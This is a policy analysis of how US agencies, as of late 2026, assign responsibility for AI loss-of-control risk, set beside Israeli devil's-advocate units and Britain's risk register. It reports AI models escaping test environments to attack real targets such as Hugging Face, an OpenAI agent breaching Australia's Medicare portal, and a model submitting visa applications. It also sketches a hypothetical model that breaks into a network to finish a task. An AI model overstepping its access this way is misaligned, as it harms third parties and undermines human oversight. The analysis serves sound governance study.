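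Fear of blame may be one cause of the delay. Before a new system can run on a Pentagon network, a named official must sign an authorization and accept the risk. That official has the same reasons to be cautious as an FDA reviewer. The practitioner who told IST that the military has almost no tolerance for failed programs was describing the same problem.

If this diagnosis is right, pressure for speed corrects a real bias. Hegseth's memo calls for "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning", which should reduce the penalty for a failed trial. Officials who no longer fear blame for an honest failure can move faster and still run the tests. Waiving the tests is another way to move faster, but it leaves faults undiscovered.

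The case for speed is also stronger for some uses than for others. The 30-day target is the same for a chatbot that writes routine letters and an agent that helps with "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Agencies could be too cautious about the chatbot and not cautious enough about the agent.

### From the 2024 memorandum to NSPM-11

President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 also told agencies to adopt AI faster, but its full title, given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, ends with "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". An accompanying framework banned some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and keep people in charge. Officials could waive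 these safeguards if they justified the waiver in writing. Biden left office three months later, so the memorandum had little time to change agencies' habits while a president still supported it.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House argued that Biden's memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. NSPM-11 requires agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and to revise their buying procedures within 120 days.

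Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. These are close to the opposites of misalignment and loss of control, and neither definition mentions an attacker. Agencies must prioritize research on both. Agencies also had until about October 3 to send White House officials standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks.

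This is evidence against the prediction that agencies will treat loss of control only as the work of an enemy. The evidence is mixed, though, because the risk strategy's stated aim is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems, the traditional goals of computer security. Commanders and agency heads are explicitly accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but NSPM-11 doesn't explicitly make them accountable for keeping AI controllable.

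Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Soldiers shouldn't depend on a system that its supplier can switch off in battle, but this safeguard could also make AI harder to control. A company that discovered a dangerous fault in its model would have to persuade the government to act, and the government would need staff who could understand the warning.

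| Document | How officials show progress | Who must justify a decision | Duties on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum and framework | Lists of high-impact uses | Officials who waive a safeguard | Risk assessments, tests and human oversight for high-impact uses |
| January 2026 memo | Speed, use and mission impact | Officials who refuse a data request | None specific to control |
| NSPM-11 | Updated policies by set dates | Agency heads who keep a supplier that repeatedly breaks the policy | Steerable and controllable systems, research and testing methods |

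EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights. NSPM-11's duties on control could be equally hollow, or they could give a worried official something to cite. A project leader subject to both NSPM-11 and the January memo must test thoroughly and field new models within a month. The monthly reports directly measure only the fielding of models, so fielding will probably take priority when the two duties conflict.

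### What has followed

The Pentagon has made visible progress in adopting AI. In May 2026, before Trump signed NSPM-11, it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later the officials in charge of the effort set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

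The rules for such weapons have come more slowly. NSPM-11 gave Hegseth until early September to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that this version also makes certain senior officials responsible for overseeing how the military develops, tests and uses these weapons.

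Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter released by his office against revising the Pentagon's directive in a way that shortened testing or weakened human judgment over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued that the directive mainly needed tighter definitions. A Senate panel approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By early December there was no public confirmation that the Pentagon had issued the revised directive.

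NSPM-11 lets agencies classify the testing methods, so outsiders may never learn whether agencies delivered them on time. Agencies get good publicity from announcing deals with AI companies, but they may have to keep useful tests for hidden faults secret. The public record may therefore overstate the government's interest in adoption relative to testing.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January memo also required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the company's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance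 law hadn't caught up with AI. The company agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24 Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or use an emergency production law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael told Amodei in an email that the two sides were "very close here".

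The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Michael said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it for permission whenever they needed an exception to its limits. He also warned that the company might alter Claude during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military can't base its plans on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a vital system.

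On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticizing them in public, after two years of praising its work under the same restrictions. The evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

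The Pentagon had also labeled Anthropic a risk under a separate law from 2018, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label 2–1 on September 25. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for regulation. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had concluded that one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. She found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon.

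At the hearing in May, Neomi Rao, one of the judges in the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". Rao's worry is reasonable, but it also supports Anthropic's position, because if nobody can reliably predict what Claude will do, that is a good reason not to let it choose whom to kill.

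The label applied under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the military's systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

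Other suppliers have already seen how setting limits can hurt a company. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The punishment was only partial, however. Officials kept discussing Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, with the company, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it in the spring. A smaller company with a less valuable product might have fared worse.

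NSPM-11 made the threat more general by requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head who makes an exception must report it to the White House within 30 days. Those policies include controllability, so an agency could in principle drop a company for supplying AI that operators can't control. So far, though, the administration has made an example only of a company that wanted more limits.

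The message to officials is less direct, because the dispute concerned a company's contracts and not anyone's career. Still, an official who wants a contract to rule out autonomous killing must now side with a company the president has called "RADICAL LEFT". Reporting that a model has failed a controllability test should be safer, since NSPM-11 requires agencies to care about the result.

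## Which agencies answer for AI loss of control

NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to keep control of the AI they use, but a model can also escape from the company that is building it, before any agency buys it. At least seven federal bodies have some claim to deal with that danger.

| Body | Main job | Money and staff | Duty closest to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Testing advanced AI models | $10 million a year | Tests models that companies volunteer |
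| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepting foreign communications and protecting military networks | Secret | Its director decides which models have strong enough cyber skills to need special review |
| CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security | Protecting civilian government networks | Lost about a third of its staff in 2025 | Helps design that review |
| Treasury | Public finances and sanctions | Made no specific request for its new AI clearinghouse in the 2027 budget | Coordinates the repair of software flaws |
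| Energy | Nuclear weapons and scientific research | Runs 17 national laboratories | Helps companies secure data centers and advanced AI |
| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinating the intelligence agencies | Announced in 2025 that the office would lose over 40 percent of its staff | Chairs the president's AI task force |
| White House cyber and science offices | Advising the president | Small staffs | Help manage CAISI |

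CAISI's budget figure is the only one limited to AI testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at about an eighth of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart.

None of the duties in the last column makes an official responsible for stopping a company's model from escaping. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for research on controlling AI systems, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with CAISI's help, but doing that research doesn't make either agency answerable for a loss of control. California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to report certain serious incidents, including a loss of control that injures or kills someone, to the state's emergency services office.

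### The fight over who tests models

CAISI was in a weak position before the fight began. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", though he still wanted it to check that commercial AI was secure. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the administration dropped its choice for the center's next director in April 2026. According to ABC News, he had lasted only days. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk the month before, so his work there may have counted against him, but the timing doesn't prove it.

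That spring Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed security officials. It found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Anthropic kept the model from the public. The Trump administration had repealed Biden's AI rules on its first day, but in early May Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was considering an order to give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before they went on sale.

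Three groups disagreed over AI testing and regulation, in a contest that one person described to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*) as a "knife fight". Commerce officials wanted CAISI to keep testing models under voluntary agreements with companies. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release, and the National Cyber Director's office proposed a large testing center under the Director of National Intelligence. Pro-industry aides thought any regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead.

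The Commerce Department argued that companies would stop cooperating if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. An article in Lawfare, a national security law site, said the intelligence center made a lot of sense because the agencies know cybersecurity and AI well, but noted that CAISI had a head start.

Two parts of the government competed for responsibility over AI, which doesn't fit the idea that agencies neglect it because nobody wants the job. The security officials wanted *more* scrutiny of American models, while the resistance came from aides close to industry. But they competed mainly over testing models' hacking skills, which suits the intelligence agencies' existing methods and would probably bring money and prestige. Nobody seems to have fought over the duller job of checking whether models do what their developers intended.

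CAISI announced on May 5 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. Within days its staff had to take the announcement down, and nobody told them why. A source told Axios, in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, that this happened while the White House was working out its order.

On May 21 President Trump canceled the signing ceremony for the order at the last minute. According to The Next Web, the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government. Officials had worked on it for months, so fear of being blamed for slowing the country down hadn't stopped them from proposing it. Trump stopped the order himself, after lobbying by his allies in Silicon Valley, saying he worried that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

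### Executive Order 14409

Twelve days later Trump signed a different order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting others, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
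3. Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that hospitals, banks or utilities can strengthen their defenses before the model spreads.

The order states that nothing in this review authorizes a mandatory license for new models. Other parts tell agencies to protect their networks against "external threats" and tell prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. The order never mentions misalignment or loss of control. The main federal hacking law, which the order cites, punishes intentional intrusions, so it would be hard to apply to an AI agent that broke into a network without being told to.

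The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a continuing shift away from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, and toward protecting AI from attackers. Axios notes that the order gives CAISI no role, although it directs the agencies in charge to consult the head of CAISI's parent institute.

Tests of hacking skill are still relevant to loss of control, because a model that can break into a well-defended network might also break out of its own test environment. But they don't measure how a model tends to behave. Suppose two models can each break into 30 of 100 test networks. Operators then give each model a task it can't finish with the access it has. The first model stops and reports the problem, and the second breaks into another network to finish the task. Both would get the same score on the hacking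 tests, although only the second has a dangerous fault.

The order also makes officials much easier to blame for misuse of a model than for loss of control. If a criminal shut down a power grid using a model that the NSA had failed to designate, investigators would know which official had made that decision. If a model with the wrong goal escaped from a laboratory, they would find no such decision and no official who should have made one.

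Even for cyber risks, the order spreads much of the work. Three agencies design the voluntary review, and they must consult three other offices. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of harm, a 60 percent chance that investigators trace it to the review, and a penalty of 10 points for whoever takes the blame. An official in sole charge has an expected penalty of 0.6 points. If six officials are equally likely to be the one who is blamed, each has an expected penalty of only 0.1. (The numbers are invented, and a real inquiry might blame several people at once.)

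The order also relies on existing funds, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the new work, according to the Congressional Research Service. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that a "talent exodus" could open a gap between the administration's policy and what it carries out. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that gutting agencies undermines trust in the government's ability to oversee AI.

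There was a good case for putting cyber risks first. Mythos had just shown that AI could find flaws in widely used software, and agencies had only weeks to get them fixed. In early June, the public evidence for loss of control still came mostly from experiments. An official who cared only about the public interest might have written much the same order, though probably with a sentence or two about models that don't obey their operators.

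### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI stopped publishing reports a week after the order. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the unit to withhold its assessments until the order took effect. Companies would keep submitting models, but most results would stay secret.

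Secrecy makes sense for some tests. A detailed account of how a model broke into a bank's software, for example, could help criminals do the same. There is less reason to keep secret a test of whether a model ignores its operators' limits, because outside researchers could check the results and perhaps help fix the problem. Secrecy also protects officials, because if they ignored a public warning, it would be evidence against them later.

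Members of Congress asked for an explanation. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office argues that open findings benefit future researchers and that leading AI companies trust CAISI's experts. It adds that the center has publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and published research on security vulnerabilities. The letter's references to the contest with China were evidently meant to strengthen the case for open testing, and this may well have been the most persuasive argument available.

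The director who took over after the April dismissal resigned within a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. About six months before the report, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the unit. By October the unit had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

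In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the unit's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the move could give the unit more prominence and perhaps more money.

Testers who work near the president can warn him faster than testers in a small Commerce unit can. But in Latham's model of intelligence estimates, people whose jobs depend on a president have reason to tell him what he already believes, and Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails. The arrangement also makes blame harder to assign. If the unit missed a dangerous fault, Commerce could point to the White House's instructions, and the White House could say that the unit belongs to Commerce.

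Turnover makes this worse, because officials may leave before a failure comes to light. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks, a chief architect of the administration's AI policy, was stepping back, and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave.

### Britain's change of name

In February 2025 the British government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing.

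This looks like the recasting that the theory of turf predicts, because every danger on the ministers' list comes from an enemy. But the institute kept researchers working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. The new name may even have helped by making the work easier to defend to colleagues who thought safety slowed growth.

So a change of name doesn't show that an agency has dropped the subject. CAISI losing its public reports and permanent director matters more than it dropping the word "safety" from its name.

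### The task force

Trump changed course again in the fall, after what ABC News calls alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. On September 22 he said the government would watch the industry closely through the Justice Department. A week later he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to a voluntary accord. The companies promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but the administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises.

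On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said their first purpose was to keep America leading the world in AI. Clayton said they would assess its risks while preventing overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

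Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the civilian cyber agency, has no seat. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has no seat either, so none of the four leaders comes from it.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gives it until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists them as cyber risks to vital services, dangers from biology and other technology that can be used for good or harm, and "model control and accountability". The third is close to loss of control and is separate from cybersecurity. The June executive order had left the subject out.

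The task force also divided up the work. Clayton and Cairncross will run a group on the accord. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and other problems. But Michael also receives the Pentagon's monthly reports on how fast it deploys AI. If a company warned him about a fault in a model the military had just installed, he would have to weigh the warning against the target others judge him by, though he could also act on the warning faster than almost anyone else.

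Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, describes a different division of labor in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He says the task force will let companies lead on safety while it assesses how adversaries misuse AI and shapes standards to limit that misuse. He expects companies to form a body that regulates its own members, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, which Clayton supervised when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

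Nguyen predicts that companies left to themselves would measure whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical skills are, and how controllable and aligned it is. He thinks the national security community would care more about whether a model can produce classified insights. If he is right, the government will handle threats from adversaries and leave loss of control to the companies whose models might escape.

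Such a split makes some sense because the companies understand their models better than any agency does and can fix them directly. But they lose money when they delay a release. Nguyen himself argues that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge their own work. He suggests bringing in a national laboratory such as Sandia and setting rules for notifying the government of major incidents.

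### How officials responded to the incidents

The government's firmest action came in June 2026, when it ordered two advanced models shut down. The shutdown lasted 18 days. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model that showed advanced cyber capabilities. By that account, the government acted because of the model's capabilities, not because the model had disobeyed instructions.

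The shutdown is strong evidence that officials don't always choose speed. They took a leading American product out of use during a race with China, in the same month that Trump signed an order disclaiming any power to license models. But Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, so the shutdown doesn't show that officials would treat a company they liked the same way. It could also make other companies less willing to volunteer models for testing, after seeing a rival lose access to its own product.

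The July escapes were much closer to loss of control. AI systems left their developers' test environments and acted against real targets. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI, whose models caused the incident, published its own account of it. The industry mostly just had to make promises, since the September accord relies on what Trump called "tremendous self-policing".

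In June, an OpenAI agent had also broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologized, and by November Australia was planning tougher rules. American officials had less reason to fear for their jobs, because the people whose data was at risk don't vote in American elections.

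On September 18, CNN reported that a military document drafted with AI had wrongly described the cargo of a Chinese ship. No AI system escaped control, but such an error can exaggerate a threat even if everyone involved is careful about their career and honest about China. It is also easy to trace, because the people who approved the document can be asked what they checked. That gives commanders a reason to be strict about AI that writes reports, whatever they think about AI that might escape.

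As soon as the task force started work, it had to deal with a case in which a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. That week its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". The objection to late reports would apply equally to the Medicare breach. But Stan reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it wasn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

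### Who took the blame

In June the administration treated the danger from advanced AI almost entirely as a cyber threat. This fits the prediction that security agencies will recast a diffuse hazard to suit their existing work, although Mythos gave them a legitimate reason to start with hacking. The later incidents make it harder to tell whether agencies were recasting the danger, because the victims did experience them as cyber incidents. Hugging Face and the Australian government needed to fix the vulnerabilities in their systems regardless of who or what had exploited them, while OpenAI had to find out why its models had broken in.

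By October officials were dealing with that problem more openly. The science advisers' report treated model control as a separate topic, and the task force was demanding prompt warnings about a model that had acted against its developer's wishes. Visible incidents seem to have made the subject a higher priority within about three months, as the penalty model would predict. Public anxiety, pressure from Australia and Trump's change of mind probably also contributed.

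The blame fell on the AI companies. The task force warned them about what it would not tolerate, but didn't say what would happen to officials who ignored a warning. Blaming the companies is reasonable, since they built the models and ran the tests, but it also spares officials from explaining why no agency was responsible for checking those tests. By contrast, when Nvidia's chips reached China, senators wanted the name of the official responsible.

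Michael's reporting system could change this even if nobody intends it to. Once companies send their warnings through an official channel, there should be a record of who received each warning and when. After the next escape, investigators could ask the recipients what they did about the warnings.

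## Devil's-advocate units and national risk registers

A record of warnings helps only if somebody writes them and somebody else has a duty to act on them. Some governments pay officials to disagree with their colleagues, which should produce more warnings. Some also list every serious danger and assign each one to a department.

### Israel's official dissenters

After the 1973 war, Israel set up a unit in military intelligence to challenge the directorate's own assessments. Its name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how it works. Kuperwasser ran the research division, whose work the unit criticizes, until 2006, so he knew the unit well but had some reason to present it favorably.

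The staff are experienced officers with a reputation for original thinking, and the analysts respect them. Their memos go directly to the office of the director of military intelligence and to all major decision makers. Kuperwasser describes no legal protection for their careers. They rely on their standing, their access and a culture whose slogan is "Freedom of opinion, discipline in action".

That makes them dependent on the director. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 history of the unit, reports that it was most effective when the director trusted its head. The unit's influence rose and fell over five decades, and its criticism strained relations with the analysts. One director, Tamir Hayman, decided to make the unit civilian. This could free its staff from worrying about their next military promotion, but they would still need the director's goodwill.

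Ordinary analysts can also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser says senior officers don't criticize analysts who do this, but analysts seldom do it. He suggests this may be because official assessments already include their views, though fear of annoying a superior would explain it equally well.

### The warnings of September 2023

The unit's head warned four times in the weeks before Hamas attacked on October 7, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a television report. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He sent notes to decision makers throughout the army and the government on September 21 and 26. He repeated the argument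 at an annual intelligence review on September 26 and in front of the head of military intelligence the next day.

The army continued to believe that Hamas was deterred. This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack. By then he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right, but many people had received his notes and could have contradicted him. He argued from political trends and, in the published extracts, did not predict a mass invasion. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army's own investigations blamed the whole system, including political leaders, for failing to consider such an invasion.

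Some junior staff had more specific evidence but less access. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned senior intelligence officers by email that a Hamas plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", according to IDA, an American defense research institute. Lawfare describes a noncommissioned officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids.

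A former head of the devil's-advocate unit, cited by The Cipher Brief, thinks strategic warnings must draw on all available sources, not selected raw reports. A memo that combined the sergeant's evidence with the unit head's argument might have been harder to dismiss. But Stein (2024) argues that leaders' worldviews and political priorities also help explain the surprise, and a better memo might not have changed those.

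It would be unfair to judge the unit on one attack or to expect it to be right most of the time, because it argues against assessments that are usually correct. In the history that INSS reviews, the standard for such units is whether they make analysts compete over interpretations. That standard is fairer, but it makes a unit's failure very hard to detect.

### The CIA's Red Cell

Two days after the September 11 attacks, CIA director George Tenet created a Red Cell at the agency. He wanted it to "tell me things that others don't" and make senior officials uncomfortable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* says he staffed it with people willing to take their analysis "to a whole new zip code". One member, Mark Henshaw, spent three years there. Members who return to an ordinary office may end up working for someone whose assessment they attacked, so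 the director's support gives them only limited protection.

Most of the Red Cell's papers are secret, which makes its record hard to judge. One that WikiLeaks published in 2010 considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, so the group doesn't look only for threats from enemies. But it had existed for a year when the agencies produced their mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq, and it didn't prevent the mistake.

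An earlier American team had no such patron. In the 1990s six or seven experts at the Federal Aviation Administration tested airport security by trying to smuggle weapons and explosives past screeners, and they consistently succeeded. Zenko recounts in *Red Team* that agency leaders ignored their findings. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, filed a whistleblower complaint after September 11 and later said his superiors had given him menial work. The team was warning about terrorists, so a warning can be ignored even when there is an enemy behind the danger. Acting on this one would have cost the airlines money and delayed their passengers.

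### Experiments on dissent

In a 1990 review, Charles Schwenk pooled the results of experiments on devil's advocacy. People who heard a critique of an expert's plan tended to make better decisions than people who heard only the plan. Hearing a complete counterplan alongside the expert's plan had no clear advantage over hearing the expert's plan alone. Most of the experiments used students and business problems.

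In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to agree with it. Sincere dissenters stimulated better thinking than any of the three. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to come up with more arguments for what they already believed.

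The two sets of findings are compatible. An assigned critic may be better than none and still be worse than a colleague who means it. Part of the reason may be that assigned criticism contains less information. Suppose 10 of an agency's 100 assessments are wrong. A sincere colleague objects to 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones, so an objection means a 40 percent chance that the assessment is wrong. A devil's advocate who objects to all 100 tells the reader nothing by objecting, and the chance stays at 10 percent. The reader has to judge the argument itself, which takes time that a busy minister may not have. (The numbers are invented.)

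Anyone who wants to protect dissenters faces a dilemma. An official who objects at some risk to their career is more convincing than one who is paid to object, but few people will take that risk.

A devil's-advocate unit can also make an agency more hawkish. According to Kuperwasser, the Israeli unit writes papers about radical negative changes that the defense establishment thinks unlikely. Suppose an agency overrates five threats and underrates five others by the same amount. If the unit finds and corrects only the underrated ones, each correction is right, but the agency's estimates become too alarming overall. The one-sided Team B panels had a similar effect on American estimates of Soviet forces.

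A government could avoid this by requiring the unit to challenge alarming estimates as often as reassuring ones and to ask about dangers that don't come from an enemy.

### How Britain scores a danger

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a more detailed government assessment. The July 2026 edition covers 95 risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the scoring, which works as follows for a pandemic caused by an unknown disease:

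1. Officials describe a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version after they exclude highly unlikely extremes. Here, half the population falls ill. A government assessment published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) assumed that 4 percent of the sick would need hospital care and 2.5 percent would die. In a population of about 67 million, that means 1.34 million people in hospital and about 840,000 deaths, the figures DHSC, the health department, quotes from the 2025 register.
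2. They estimate the chance that this happens within five years. They put it at 5 to 25 percent, which scores 4 out of 5.
3. They assess the harm in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and the environment. The most severe effects determine the score, which is 5, or catastrophic.
4. A lead department plans for the risk. For infectious disease in England it is DHSC, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own leads.

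Expert panels from inside and outside government review the scores, but disagreement remains. In June 2026 Britain's health security agency put the chance of a flu or coronavirus pandemic within five years above 25 percent, according to *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* (Le Net, 2026). That would score 5 for likelihood, although the agency may have meant a milder pandemic.

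The government scores the likelihood of attacks over two years and of hazards over five, because threats from enemies change faster. This makes attacks look less likely than hazards with the same yearly chance. A cyberattack with a 4 percent chance over two years scores 3, while a flood with the same yearly chance would have a nearly 10 percent chance over five years and score 4.

The register gives little support to the idea that security officials ignore dangers that don't involve an enemy. The guide's list of the most significant risks starts with a pandemic, a loss of drinking water and a national power cut. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a department gets the money to prepare.

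### Where AI appears

The guide classifies AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security, the economy or people's way of life. Chronic risks don't get the five-point impact score. The guide also mentions that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning. He said the science department's separate AI risk register already covered such scenarios, but didn't say whether the next main register would. The seven risks added to the main register in July concern water systems, data infrastructure, digital failures, interference in democracy, the courts and gas pipelines, so loss of control apparently still has no entry of its own there.

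The chronic label suits a society's gradual dependence on AI, but a model's sudden escape would be an acute emergency. Its likelihood could be scored. The median answer in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey was 33 percent within ten years, which is about 18 percent over five years if the yearly chance is constant. That is the same likelihood band as a pandemic. The impact would be much harder to agree on, since it could range from a nuisance to a catastrophe.

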